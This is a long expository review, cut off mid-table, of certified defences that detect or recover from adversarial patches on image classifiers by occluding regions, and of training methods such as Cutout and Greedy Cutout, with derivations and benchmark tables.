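# Training image classifiers to agree on occluded images for certified detection of adversarial patches

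## How patch detection by occlusion works and what it asks of the classifier

An image classifier assigns a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of an image whose pixels an attacker sets to make the classifier get the label wrong. The rest of the image is unchanged. Brown and colleagues introduced the attack in 2017 and showed that it also works in the physical world, where an attacker can print the patch and stick it on an object in view of a camera. The usual example is a sticker on a road sign. The attacker can change the pixels inside the patch by any amount, whereas older adversarial attacks change pixels all over the image by amounts too small to see.

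The first defences tried to locate the patch. One mapped the pixels that most influenced the prediction and painted over areas where they were suspiciously dense. Another smoothed away fine detail. *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) reports that Chiang and colleagues broke both with attacks tailored to them.

McCoyd and colleagues detect patches without trying to locate them. Their detector blanks one region of the image after another, classifies each blanked copy and compares the labels. Wherever the patch sits, at least one blanked region hides all of it, so the attacker has no influence on that copy. This is enough to prove that, on a given image, any allowed patch either leaves the label correct or triggers an alert, a guarantee called certified detection. But the proof only covers images that the classifier still labels correctly whichever region is blanked.

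### The attacker

The guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the classifier's weights and the whole defence, chooses where to put the patch, and sets every pixel inside it to any value. The attacker gets only one patch, and its size stays within a bound that the defender fixed in advance. Most of the literature assumes a square. In symbols, the attacker turns a clean image x into

x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ z,

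where p is a grid with ones inside the patch and zeros elsewhere, z is any image whatsoever, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) tested square patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the pixels on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. The 2% patch is a common standard for comparison and measures 32 × 32 pixels on the usual 224 × 224 image. The defender has to set an upper bound on the patch size, because a larger patch may not fit under any mask, in which case the guarantee no longer holds.

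### The agreement rule

A mask is a region, usually square, that the detector blanks before classifying the image. The detector needs a covering mask set, which means that any patch of the assumed size lies wholly inside at least one mask. Xiang and colleagues build one by sliding a mask across the image in steps of s pixels. Along one axis, a patch p pixels wide always fits under some mask if the masks are at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. The second mask starts at pixel s, and any patch that extends past the end of the first mask must start there or later.

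By this formula, the masks are much larger than the patch. For the 2% patch and six mask positions per axis, the default in PatchCleanser, it gives steps of 33 pixels and 36 masks of 64 × 64 pixels. Each mask has four times the area of the patch and covers about 8% of the image. Two positions per axis require only four masks, but each covers almost a third of the image. McCoyd and colleagues moved their mask one pixel at a time, which produces 484 copies to classify even for a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit.

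The detector makes one copy of the image for each mask, with the area under that mask blanked out, and runs an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, on every copy. If all the copies get the same label (called "agreement" from here on), the detector returns that label. Otherwise, it raises an alert.

The proof is nearly as short. Take a clean image x with true label y, and suppose the base classifier f gets every one-mask copy right, so that f(x ⊙ m) = y for every mask m in the set. (Here m has zeros in the blanked region and ones elsewhere.) Now the attacker adds a patch and produces x′. Some mask m\* hides the whole patch. The two images differ only inside the patch, so blanking that region makes them identical:

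x′ ⊙ m\* = x ⊙ m\*, and therefore f(x′ ⊙ m\*) = y.

Whatever the attacker does, the classifier assigns the true label y to one occluded copy of the attacked image. If it assigns the same label to all the copies, that label must be y, so the answer is correct. If the labels differ, the detector raises an alert.

The argument does not depend on the other 35 copies, so it holds even if the attacker controls all of them. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2021) uses a slightly stricter version in which the label of the unmasked image must also match, and the same proof works.

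Papers differ on exactly what to guarantee. Huang and colleagues promise to detect every patch that changes the predicted label, and so do Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *CrossCert*. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, promise to detect every patch that produces a wrong label. The two promises differ only on images that the classifier already mislabels without a patch, and the one-mask condition almost never holds for those images. Of 8,751 ImageNet images that one classifier mislabelled, only one had the true label on all its masked copies.

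Checking the condition requires the true label, so it is done on a test set. A deployed detector can't tell whether a given image is certified. Huang and colleagues therefore interpret the guarantee statistically, using the share of test images that meet the condition to estimate how often the detector will be both correct and safe on images that resemble the test set.

If an image fails the condition, the proof no longer covers it, and an attacker may be able to evade the detector. Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe a 50 km/h sign that the classifier reads correctly, but reads as a 100 km/h sign under some of the masks. An attacker can put the patch where one of those masks will hide it. The classifier already reads that masked copy as 100, so the attacker only has to make it read the other copies as 100 too. All the copies then agree, and the detector raises no alert. When the same team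 attacked such images with a 32-pixel patch, they evaded the detector on almost all of them on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes), and on more than a quarter of them on GTSRB, a German traffic-sign benchmark.

### How to score a detector

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system classifies correctly and that carry the guarantee. A false alert is an alert on an image that contains no patch.

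Clean accuracy, the accuracy on unattacked images, is hard to compare across papers because they differ on whether an alert counts as an error. McCoyd and colleagues count it as one. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, their classifier labelled 92.5% of unblanked images correctly, but at the most sensitive of their three reported settings the clean accuracy of the whole detector was 78.8%. Huang and colleagues ignore alerts and report the accuracy of the base classifier, as do Zhou and colleagues (2025). Under that definition, false alerts don't lower a detector's clean accuracy, so the false alert rate has to be reported as well.

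Under the plain agreement rule, when a clean image gets its correct label without an alert, all its masked copies agree on the true label, which is the condition for the certificate. So if alerts count as errors, clean accuracy equals certified accuracy. If alerts don't count as errors and the unmasked label is part of the comparison, certified accuracy equals clean accuracy times the share of correctly classified images that raise no alert.

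Measurements by Zhou and colleagues (2025) on ImageNet, with a 2% patch, show this. The base classifier was right on 82.5% of the images, and the detector raised a false alert on 16.0% of those, so certified accuracy was 69.3% (82.5% × 0.84). Out of 100 ordinary photographs, the detector returned about 69 correct labels and about 7 wrong ones without an alert. It raised an alert on the other 24, of which the classifier had about 13 right and 11 wrong.

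A classifier that handles missing regions better therefore produces more certificates and fewer false alerts. Some detectors weaken the link between certificates and alerts by adding a confidence threshold, so that a low-confidence prediction on an occluded copy can disagree without triggering an alert.

### Why agreement is hard to get

The agreement rule works with any base classifier, but two families matter in practice. A convolutional network (CNN), such as the widely used ResNet, slides small filters over the whole pixel grid, including blanked areas. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square tokens, often 16 × 16 pixels, and relates them through a mechanism called attention, which allows some tokens to be left out altogether. People rarely train either kind from scratch for this purpose. They usually fine-tune a network, which means taking one already trained on a large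 collection of images and training it a little further, for instance on images with randomly blanked squares (an augmentation called Cutout).

A classifier that is accurate on average can still do badly here. Suppose it mislabels 1% of images under any given mask, and errors under different masks are independent. An image passes only if all 36 masked copies are classified correctly, which happens with probability 0.99^36, or about 70%. For 90% of images to pass, the error rate per mask would have to drop to about 0.3%.

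Real errors aren't independent across masks, and this matters more than the exact average error, because an image passes only if the classifier is right under every mask. Suppose the error is 1% under each of 36 masks. If each error falls on a different image, 36% of the images fail and 64% pass. If the same 1% of images fails under every mask, 99% pass.

There is direct evidence that errors cluster. McCoyd and colleagues plotted the predicted label for every mask position on images of handwritten digits. Most clean images had the same label at nearly every position, with perhaps a few scattered errors, but a small number had wrong labels across large groups of adjacent positions. Errors also concentrate on particular masks. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the error of a small, normally trained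 CNN under each of 36 masks on GTSRB. The error was about 3% under masks at the border, but between 50% and 59% under the four masks over the centre, where the digits are.

An image passes only if the classifier is correct under all 36 masks, so the worst mask limits how many images can pass. The classifier mislabels 59% of these signs under one mask, so at most 41% could pass, even if it made no errors under the other 35. Training that reduces the error under the border masks from 3% to 1% would improve the average, but it wouldn't help a sign that is mislabeled when its digits are covered.

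### One mask for detection, two for recovery

Detection can leave the user with an alert but no label. Certified recovery is the stronger guarantee that the defence returns the correct label despite the patch. PatchCleanser provides this guarantee through a procedure Xiang and colleagues call double masking.

The first round uses the agreement rule. If all the one-mask copies agree, the method returns their label. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and blanks a second region in addition to the first, once for every mask in the set. If all the resulting two-mask copies keep the minority label, the method returns that label. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

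This works for every image with two-mask correctness, which means that

f(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for every pair of masks m₀ and m₁.

If the first mask hides the patch, the second only covers more of a clean image, so the label stays y for every second mask. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks hides it, and the label under that mask is y. The second round therefore always rejects a wrong label. If the first-round majority label is wrong, the true label is in the minority, and the second round identifies it.

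The pairs include each mask paired with itself. Blanking the same region twice is the same as blanking it once, so setting m₀ = m₁ turns the two-mask condition into the one-mask condition. Every image that qualifies for certified recovery therefore also qualifies for certified detection with the same classifier and masks, but the reverse doesn't hold. A recovery result is thus a lower bound for detection, which is useful because many papers on training for occlusion report only recovery.

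The lower bound can be loose because recovery requires much more of the classifier. With 36 masks, Saxena and colleagues count 666 copies of each image that the classifier has to get right, 36 with a single mask and 630 with a pair of different masks. If the classifier erred independently on 1% of copies, it would get all 666 right for 0.99^666 of the images, or about one in a thousand. PatchCleanser with a ViT certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a 2% patch, so real errors must fall largely on the same images.

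Xiang and colleagues also compared the two guarantees directly. They implemented the Minority Reports detector alongside their own method, with the same masks, on ImageNet with a 2% patch and a ViT:

| Guarantee | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, best certified result | 74.3% | between 74.3% and about 84% |
| Detection, tuned for clean accuracy | about 60% | about 84% |
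| Recovery | 62.1% | 83.9% |

The top row gives a range for clean accuracy because the paper shows it only as a point on a graph. It is at least 74.3%, since every certified image is also classified correctly, and below 84%, because the detector's threshold trades clean accuracy for certificates. The middle row shows that at equal clean accuracy, detection certified no more images than the harder guarantee, even though detection is the easier one. Detection certified more images only where it gave up clean accuracy.

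Researchers disagree about whether to aim for certified detection or certified recovery. Xiang and colleagues object that an attacker can make a detector raise the alarm every time, which is no use in a car without a human driver to take over. Huang and colleagues reply that a warning is better than an unreliable answer when there is something to fall back on. They add that recovery performs poorly, citing 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet. PatchCleanser had already more than doubled that figure, though they say they didn't know of it when they finished their draft. They also argue that nobody can recover the label when the patch covers the part of the image that matters. They are right, but this favours detection less than it seems to, because a mask that hides such a patch hides the same part of the image, so the one-mask condition will usually fail too. The detector may still raise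 an alert, but this isn't guaranteed.

Both conditions get harder to meet as the masks grow. In PatchCleanser's recovery tests on ImageNet, cutting the number of masks from 36 to four reduced the time per image from 672 to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy fell from 62.2% to 44.3%. With 36 masks, certified accuracy was 46.1% for a patch of 64 × 64 pixels and 20.5% for a patch half as wide as the image. Clean accuracy barely changed, staying above 80% in all these cases, so high clean accuracy does not imply high certified accuracy.

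More recent measurements don't show a large improvement. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCURE, a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser, on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch and found 81.4% clean accuracy and 53.4% certified recovery. Detection with the same classifier and masks would therefore certify at least 53.4%. The 69.3% for plain agreement in 2025 is below the best figure from 2021, but the classifiers and their training differ, so the comparison isn't a reliable measure of progress.

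## The case for training on randomly placed occlusions

The simplest way to prepare a classifier for missing regions is to remove regions from its training images. Each time the network processes a training image, the training program blanks a square at a random position and leaves the label unchanged. This adds almost no computation, works with any architecture and requires no knowledge of which regions matter. The argument for it is that masking defences do badly without such training, and that an ordinary pretrained network needs little else. The first claim has good support for convolutional networks, but the second holds better on some datasets than on others.

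### Cutout began as a remedy for overfitting

*Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (DeVries and Taylor, 2017) introduced the technique to reduce overfitting, not to defend against adversarial patches. Large networks tend to overfit, which means they fit peculiarities of the training images and do worse on new ones. Dropout, a standard remedy, switches off random units during training. It works less well in convolutional layers because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information, so the network can still get most of what a missing pixel held from the pixels around it. Cutout blanks a whole square of the input, so a dog's head, for instance, disappears from every later layer too. DeVries and Taylor wanted the network to use more of the picture and depend less on a few telltale features. They also wanted to prepare it for real scenes, where one object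 often hides part of another.

In their first version, they recorded which areas of each training image activated the network most strongly, and blanked those areas the next time the image came up. This often hid heads, legs or wheels. They then found that a square of fixed size at a random position worked just as well, so they used that simpler method.

The size of the square mattered more than its shape. On 32 × 32 images, the best square measured 16 × 16 pixels for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but only 8 × 8 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. DeVries and Taylor suggest this is because finer distinctions depend on small details, which the surrounding context can't replace. They also had to let the square extend past the edge of the image, so that some training images stayed mostly visible. Leaving half the images untouched worked about as well.

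On CIFAR-10, Cutout reduced the error of a wide residual network from 3.87% to 3.08%. On SVHN, a set of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, the error fell from 1.60% to 1.30%. These errors were measured on whole images, whereas a patch detector needs accuracy on occluded images.

### The Minority Reports recipe

For their 2020 detector, McCoyd and colleagues blanked a randomly placed square in each training image every time it was used, as in Cutout, and made two changes to the network.

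They added a fourth input channel to the network, alongside the three colour channels of a CIFAR-10 image. It holds a 0 where a pixel is blank and a 1 where it is visible, so the network can distinguish a blanked square from a plain grey object. They also replaced the ordinary convolutions with sparsity-invariant ones, which Uhrig, Schneider and colleagues (2017) developed in *Sparsity Invariant CNNs* for laser scans with many missing measurements.

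An ordinary convolution multiplies the pixels under a small filter by the filter's weights, adds up the results and adds a constant b. If some of those pixels are blank, the sum changes simply because fewer pixels contribute to it. The sparsity-invariant version adds up the visible pixels only and divides by their number:

f(u,v) = Σ o(u+i, v+j) · x(u+i, v+j) · w(i,j) / (Σ o(u+i, v+j) + ε) + b

Here x is the image, w is the filter weights, and o is 1 for visible pixels and 0 for blank ones. Both sums run over all positions (i,j) in the filter, and the tiny constant ε prevents division by zero where no pixels are visible.

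When a 3 × 3 filter whose weights are all 1 covers an area of uniform brightness 0.6, an ordinary convolution (leaving out b) gives 5.4 if all nine pixels are visible and 1.8 if six are blank. The sparsity-invariant convolution gives 0.6 both times. But it corrects only for the number of missing pixels, not for what they would have shown. A filter that detects vertical edges, with weights of 1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and −1 in the right, should give 0 on the same uniform area. If the right column of pixels is blank, the sparsity-invariant convolution gives 0.3, so the network still registers an edge that isn't there.

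The markers have to pass through each layer of the network along with the image. After each layer, a position counts as visible if at least one position under the filter was visible. With 3 × 3 filters, a blank square loses one pixel on every side per layer, so a 7 × 7 square (the size of McCoyd and colleagues' masks) disappears after four layers. Later convolutions treat every position as visible.

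It is unclear how much these two changes help a patch detector. Uhrig and colleagues trained networks to fill in depth maps on synthetic street scenes with 5% of the pixels visible, then tested them on real laser data. An ordinary convolutional network with a mask channel was off by 16.2 metres on average, and the sparsity-invariant one by 0.72 metres. When they trained on the real data as well, the gap was much smaller, at 0.79 against 0.68 metres on the validation images. A patch detector is closer to this second case, since the developer knows in advance what the masks will look like and can train on similar ones. The detector also blanks one solid square, whereas the depth maps had scattered gaps.

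McCoyd and colleagues tested the defence without occlusion training and found it "extremely ineffective". They call occlusion training essential, but give no figures for this experiment. They also don't say whether the network kept its mask channel. If it did, the channel contained only ones during training, and some of the failure may come from the zeros that first appeared when the detector blanked regions.

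Training with occlusions did not noticeably reduce accuracy on whole images. Over four runs, the CIFAR-10 network averaged 92.5% with or without them. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the average fell from 94.1% to 93.8%, a difference within the variation between runs. On handwritten digits, it rose from 99.58% to 99.63%.

### PatchCleanser's simpler recipe

Xiang and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them for ten epochs, or passes through the training set, on each of the other datasets. They left the architecture unchanged, using neither the mask channel nor the special convolutions. In every 224 × 224-pixel training image, they blanked two 128 × 128-pixel squares at random positions, after enlarging small pictures such as those in CIFAR-10 to that size. They describe training on blanked images as optional and say it takes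 little computation.

These squares are far larger than any area the defence blanks later. A square that lies fully inside the image covers a third of it, compared with 8% for each 64 × 64 mask that PatchCleanser uses against a 2% patch. Some squares extend past the edge because their centres can fall on any pixel, but even one centred on a corner blanks 64 × 64 pixels, as much as a whole mask.

Ten epochs can be enough, at least for detection, probably because the training squares hide most of the mask regions in each image within that time. A training square fully hides a given 64 × 64 mask region whenever the square's centre falls inside that region, which happens about 8% of the time. With two squares per image, the chance is about 16% per epoch. Over ten epochs, each region has roughly an 82% chance of being fully hidden at least once, so training hides about 29 of the 36 mask regions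 in each image.

Recovery also requires correct labels when two masks are far apart, and random squares hide a given pair of distant regions much less often, because both squares have to land in the right places. This happens in little more than 1% of presentations, so over ten epochs a given image has only about a one in eight chance of appearing with that pair hidden. For most pairs, the network has to generalise from other images and other positions.

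Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, compared placing 128-pixel squares anywhere at random with drawing random pairs from the masks that the defence itself uses. Certified recovery with 36 masks differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between the two methods on five datasets, for both a ResNet and a ViT.

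Training on larger square masks than the defence uses helped on datasets of small images. Saha and colleagues trained one ResNet on masks 100 pixels wide and another on masks 69 pixels wide, then certified both with the smaller masks. The network trained on the larger masks did better on CIFAR-10 (77.4% against 73.8%) and SVHN (55.7% against 50.4%), but the two were level on ImageNet.

### What Cutout adds on six datasets

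Xiang and colleagues ran PatchCleanser with and without Cutout training on six datasets, using a ResNet, a ViT and a ResMLP. ResMLP cuts the image into blocks as a ViT does but combines them through fully connected layers instead of attention. The datasets include ImageNette, which has ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, and Flowers-102, which has photographs of 102 kinds of flower. The patch covers 2% of the image on ImageNet, ImageNette and Flowers-102, and 2.4% on the other three.

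All figures are certified recovery (two masks) in per cent. The first number in each cell is without Cutout and the second is with it.

| Dataset | ResNet | ViT | ResMLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 88.1 → 94.4 | 94.2 → 96.4 | 91.3 → 95.3 |
| ImageNet | 41.6 → 53.0 | 59.4 → 62.1 | 53.1 → 53.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4 → 78.8 | 77.5 → 89.1 | 62.0 → 78.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8 → 53.6 | 54.2 → 69.2 | 32.6 → 50.6 |
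| Flowers-102 | 61.0 → 84.8 | 96.3 → 98.0 | 60.3 → 79.2 |
| SVHN | 0.9 → 65.3 | 18.4 → 71.7 | 8.8 → 57.0 |

Cutout raised the certified share of images in all 18 comparisons. For the ResNet on CIFAR-10, that share doubled from 39.4% to 78.8%. The gain was largest on SVHN, where the defence with a ResNet labelled 96.6% of unattacked digits correctly without Cutout but certified less than 1%. Cutout raised the certified share to 65.3% without lowering clean accuracy, the share of unattacked images that the whole recovery procedure labels correctly. Clean accuracy fell in only one of the 18 comparisons, by 0.2 points.

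The table also weakens the claim that this training is necessary. A ViT trained without Cutout certified 96.3% on Flowers-102 and 59.4% on ImageNet, more than the ResNet did with Cutout on either dataset. On CIFAR-10 it came within about a percentage point of the ResNet with Cutout. Some networks evidently tolerate a good deal of occlusion without being trained for it, but on SVHN even the ViT was nearly useless without occlusion training.

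Saha and colleagues repeated the Cutout recipe with a ResNet and a ViT on five of the datasets, and their results were within 1.3 points of the originals on four of them. The exception was again SVHN, where they got 55.5% instead of 65.3% with the ResNet and 67.5% instead of 71.7% with the ViT. Neither team reports how much results vary between training runs, so the SVHN gain is uncertain by perhaps ten points, but it is still very large compared with the starting point of 0.9%.

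The table has a more serious limitation for detection, because its figures are only lower bounds and don't show how much of the improvement would carry over. A ResNet that fails under some pair of masks on nearly every SVHN image might still pass the one-mask test on many of them. In that case, Cutout would add much less to detection than the 64 points it adds to recovery. The direct evidence for detection is McCoyd and colleagues' ablation, which is reported without a number.

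This kind of training is still relevant. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends double masking to images with several labels, still describes PatchCleanser as the state of the art for images with one label. Saxena and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser, using a normally trained ResNet-50, certified recovery for 4.8% of German traffic sign images. Training on random pairs of the defence's own masks raised this to 60.0%. A small convolutional network trained from scratch went from 1.7% to 53.5%, so the benefit doesn't depend on a pretrained network. They trained each network only once, and half the time they drew one of the two masks from the middle of the image, so their sampling was not purely random.

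### Why ImageNet gains so little

On ImageNet, Cutout added 11.4 points for the ResNet but only 2.7 for the ViT and 0.7 for ResMLP. Xiang and colleagues attribute the small gains partly to the difficulty of training on ImageNet and don't elaborate. That difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the ResNet was trained on ImageNet too.

The networks had room for a larger improvement. Without Cutout, PatchCleanser with the ViT labelled 83.6% of unattacked ImageNet images correctly and certified 59.4%. About 24% of the images were therefore labelled correctly but not certified, and Cutout closed only about a ninth of that gap.

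On ImageNette, Cutout reduced the share of images that the ViT failed to certify from 5.8% to 3.6%, a cut of more than a third. On the full ImageNet, it reduced that share by only 7%, from 40.6% to 37.9%. Both datasets contain the same kind of photographs, so photographs as such don't explain the smaller relative reduction on ImageNet. The obvious difference is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of which look alike.

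Xiang and colleagues' results for individual classes are consistent with this. With the ViT, they certified every test image of hamsters and of African hunting dogs, but only 4% of the images of the Appenzeller, a Swiss dog breed with several close lookalikes. A small mask can hide the markings that distinguish one breed from another. DeVries and Taylor's finding that more classes call for smaller squares is also consistent with this, and suggests that 128-pixel squares may be too large for ImageNet. That is a guess, because they tuned the size for accuracy on whole images, and CIFAR-100 gained a lot from the large squares despite its hundred classes.

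The comparison may also favour the smaller datasets. On those, the network's only training on the task is ten epochs of fine-tuning, with or without occlusions. On ImageNet, the network has already been fully trained on the same classes before fine-tuning with Cutout begins. A short round of fine-tuning may not undo what it learned over a much longer period. If so, a network trained on occluded images from the start should do better on ImageNet, but Xiang and colleagues' comparison can't show whether it would.

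### Average loss and the worst mask

Training on random occlusions minimises an average. Saxena and colleagues write out the objective for pairs of masks. With a single mask, as detection requires, it becomes

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E₍ₘ∼π₎ ℓ( f_θ(x ⊙ m), y ).

Here θ is the network's weights, π is the distribution from which the training program draws the mask m, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to the true label y. The two E's are averages, one over training images and one over masks.

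The certificate, however, depends on the worst mask, so this average can fall a great deal without certifying a single additional image.

A low enough average loss over the masks guarantees the right label even under the worst one, because the loss can't be negative. If the network mislabels an image under some mask, it gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the usual loss (the negative logarithm of that probability) is at least 0.69. An image whose average loss over the 36 masks is below 0.69 / 36, or about 0.019, must therefore have the right label under all of them. Random training also comes to focus on the difficult masks without any search, because the easy ones contribute almost nothing to the weight updates once the network is confident about them.

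But a loss of 0.019 is very low, equivalent to giving the true label a probability of about 98% under a typical mask. A network may reach that on most images when it has ten distinct classes to choose from. It's much less plausible with 1,000 classes, where the network gets about one image in six wrong even with nothing blanked. For recovery, with 666 single masks and pairs, the average loss would have to be below about 0.001. The difficulty of reaching such low losses with 1,000 classes may partly explain why random occlusion helps a ViT so much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although nobody has tested this directly.

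Saha and colleagues base their objection on the images that fail. In some, two masks hide the whole object, which no training could fix. In others, enough of the object remains visible to identify it, but the network trained on random Cutout still mislabels it. They conclude that training on random squares leaves the network less tolerant of occlusion than it could be, so its certified accuracy understates what the same architecture could achieve.

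DeVries and Taylor's early result that random squares did as well as targeted ones doesn't answer this objection, because they compared accuracy on whole images, which doesn't reflect whether a network fails under a particular mask. A certificate depends on those failures, so Saha and colleagues went back to choosing the occlusions deliberately. Their method, Greedy Cutout, searches for the masks that raise the network's loss the most.

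## The case for training on the occlusions that hurt most

For each training image, Greedy Cutout tries masks from the detector's set, looks for the pair that gives the network the highest loss, blanks those two regions and trains the network on the result. Saha and colleagues designed it to remove the avoidable failures that remain after training with random squares, and in their experiments it improved certified recovery, which uses two masks. Nobody seems to have tested it for certified detection, which uses one.

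### Mean loss and maximum loss

Random training aims for a low mean loss over the masks, and Saha and colleagues aim for a low maximum. In the notation of the previous section, with mᵢ and mⱼ standing for any two of the detector's masks, the two objectives are:

mean: minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ average over all pairs (i, j) of ℓ( f_θ(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ), y ) ]

maximum: minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ maximum over all pairs (i, j) of ℓ( f_θ(x ⊙ mᵢ ⊙ mⱼ), y ) ]

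The maximum loss is much more closely tied to the certificate than the mean is. An image qualifies for certified recovery if its loss under the worst pair is below 0.69, whereas the mean would have to be below about 0.001 to guarantee this. Each image that fails has a maximum loss of at least 0.69, so if the maximum loss averages 0.07 over a set of images, at most about a tenth of them can fail.

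The two objectives also differ in how often the network trains on its hard cases. Suppose only one of the 630 pairs of different masks on a training image causes the network to misclassify it. Over ten epochs, random draws have less than a 2% chance of including that pair. Training on the maximum selects it every time, until the network gets it right or another pair becomes worse.

### Searching for the worst pair

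Finding the true maximum would require classifying every image under every pair of masks in every epoch. Saha and colleagues look for shortcuts, using two mask sets that both cover a patch of 39 × 39 pixels (3% of a 224 × 224 image). One set has nine masks of 100 × 100 pixels in a 3 × 3 grid, and the other has 36 masks of 69 × 69 pixels in a 6 × 6 grid.

An exhaustive search classifies 45 distinct copies of the image with the nine large masks, or 666 with the 36 small ones.

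The greedy search first tries every mask alone and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. It then leaves that mask in place and tries each of the others as a second mask. This takes 9 + 8 = 17 forward passes (runs of the network on one image) with the large masks, or 36 + 35 = 71 with the small ones.

The greedy search can miss the pair of masks that raises the loss most. For example, a classifier may recognise a bicycle as long as one wheel is visible, so hiding either wheel alone hardly raises the loss. If the first round selects the mask over the handlebars, the search never evaluates the pair that hides both wheels.

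A third version, multi-size Greedy Cutout, uses both mask sets. The small masks start every 31 pixels, and 31 + 69 = 100, so four overlapping small masks exactly cover each large one. The program can therefore find the worst large mask first, then check only the four small masks inside it.

Here is how this might go for a photograph of a beagle with its head near the top centre. The probabilities are invented, but the mask positions are real, with pixels counted from zero.

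1. The program tries the nine large masks one at a time. The network gives "beagle" a probability of at least 80% under eight of them, but only 30% when the mask at the top centre (columns 62 to 161, rows 0 to 99) hides the head. This is the first large mask.
2. The program tries the four small masks inside that region. The worst one (columns 93 to 161, rows 0 to 68) covers the muzzle and brings the probability down to 45%. This is the first small mask.
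3. The program leaves the small mask over the muzzle and adds each of the nine large masks in turn. The probability drops furthest, to 15%, under the mask at the bottom left (columns 0 to 99, rows 124 to 223). This is the second large mask.
4. With the muzzle still hidden, the program tries the four small masks inside the bottom-left region. The worst (columns 31 to 99, rows 124 to 192) gives 25%. This is the second small mask.

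The search produces two training images, one with both large masks and one with both small masks, and the network trains on both with the label "beagle". The search takes 9 + 4 + 9 + 4 = 26 forward passes, though 25 would be enough, because putting the top-centre mask back over the muzzle in step 3 recreates a copy from step 1. The search never classifies the image with both large masks. It chooses the second large mask while only the muzzle is hidden, so the large pair is a guess at the worst case.

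A normal training step takes about as much computation as three forward passes, because the backward pass that updates the weights takes roughly as much as two. By this rule of thumb, the extra forward passes bring multi-size Greedy Cutout to about 11 times the computation per image of random Cutout, the greedy search over 36 masks to about 25 times, and the exhaustive search over 36 masks to more than 200 times. Ten epochs of that exhaustive search on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images would take nearly nine billion forward passes, and Saha and colleagues didn't have enough GPUs to run it.

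### How much it adds to certified recovery

Saha and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks for ten epochs, once with PatchCleanser's random Cutout and once with multi-size Greedy Cutout. They used a ResNet, a ViT and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers. The table shows certified recovery on ImageNet with 36 masks, in per cent. Each cell lists the result for random Cutout first, then Greedy Cutout.

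| Network | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 65.2 → 65.6 | 61.2 → 63.1 | 58.1 → 62.3 |
| ResNet | 59.2 → 63.9 | 54.3 → 58.9 | 50.9 → 56.6 |
| ConvNeXt | 63.1 → 66.5 | 58.3 → 61.8 | 55.0 → 59.4 |

These are all two-mask results. Across all datasets and patch sizes, Greedy Cutout did better in all 28 comparisons with 36 masks, and it lowered clean accuracy by about a point or less. The networks also did better with grids of 16 and 25 masks, which weren't used in training, so they hadn't just learned to handle particular mask positions.

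Saha and colleagues report the rise from 58.1% to 62.3% in their abstract, and it is the ViT's largest gain on ImageNet. The ViT gained 1.9 points against a 2% patch and only 0.4 against a 1% patch. One possible reason is that the training masks fit a 3% patch, while the masks used for certification shrink with the patch. Another is that the ViT already copes with smaller occlusions. The two convolutional networks gained at least three points at every patch size.

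Some of the gains also depend on the baseline. Against a 2% patch, the gain is only one point over the 62.1% that Xiang and colleagues certified with their own ViT and random Cutout. On SVHN, Greedy Cutout raised the ResNet from 55.5% to 67.5%, but most of that 12-point gain disappears if Xiang and colleagues' higher baseline of 65.3% is right.

Jacob, Xiang and Mittal tested the method separately for *PatchDEMUX*, on photographs that each contain several kinds of object. They fine-tuned a ViT for five epochs and measured certified average precision, which is higher when a system finds more of the objects and reports fewer that aren't there. Training on occlusions of any kind raised this score by six to seven points, and Greedy Cutout scored almost one point higher than random Cutout. This is again a two-mask result, and it agrees in direction with Saha and colleagues' results, but the advantage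 is small.

They used the two-round search and skipped the multi-size version because the small masks were difficult to fit into the large ones. On 224-pixel images, the masks fit exactly for a 39-pixel patch because it has 186 possible positions along each axis, which happens to divide evenly by six. A 32-pixel patch has 193 positions, which does not divide evenly, so some of the small masks stick out of the large ones by a pixel.

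A fairer test would give random Cutout the same amount of computation. Over a hundred epochs, random squares would produce many more of the difficult pairs than over ten, and might close part of the gap. Nobody has published that comparison. More epochs may not help much, though, because Jacob, Xiang and Mittal found that their networks overfitted when trained for more than five.

### Does it matter how the program picks the masks?

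Saha and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing the training masks. The table shows certified recovery with 36 masks. Each cell lists the ResNet first and the ViT second. The patch covers 3% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on the other datasets. A dash means they report no result.

| Training masks | Extra passes | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Cutout, 128-pixel squares | 0 | 50.9 / 58.1 | 77.8 / 87.9 | 52.6 / 69.1 | 55.5 / 67.5 |
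| Random draws, small masks | 0 | 49.0 / 56.7 | 73.8 / 86.0 | 48.9 / 64.4 | 50.4 / 61.3 |
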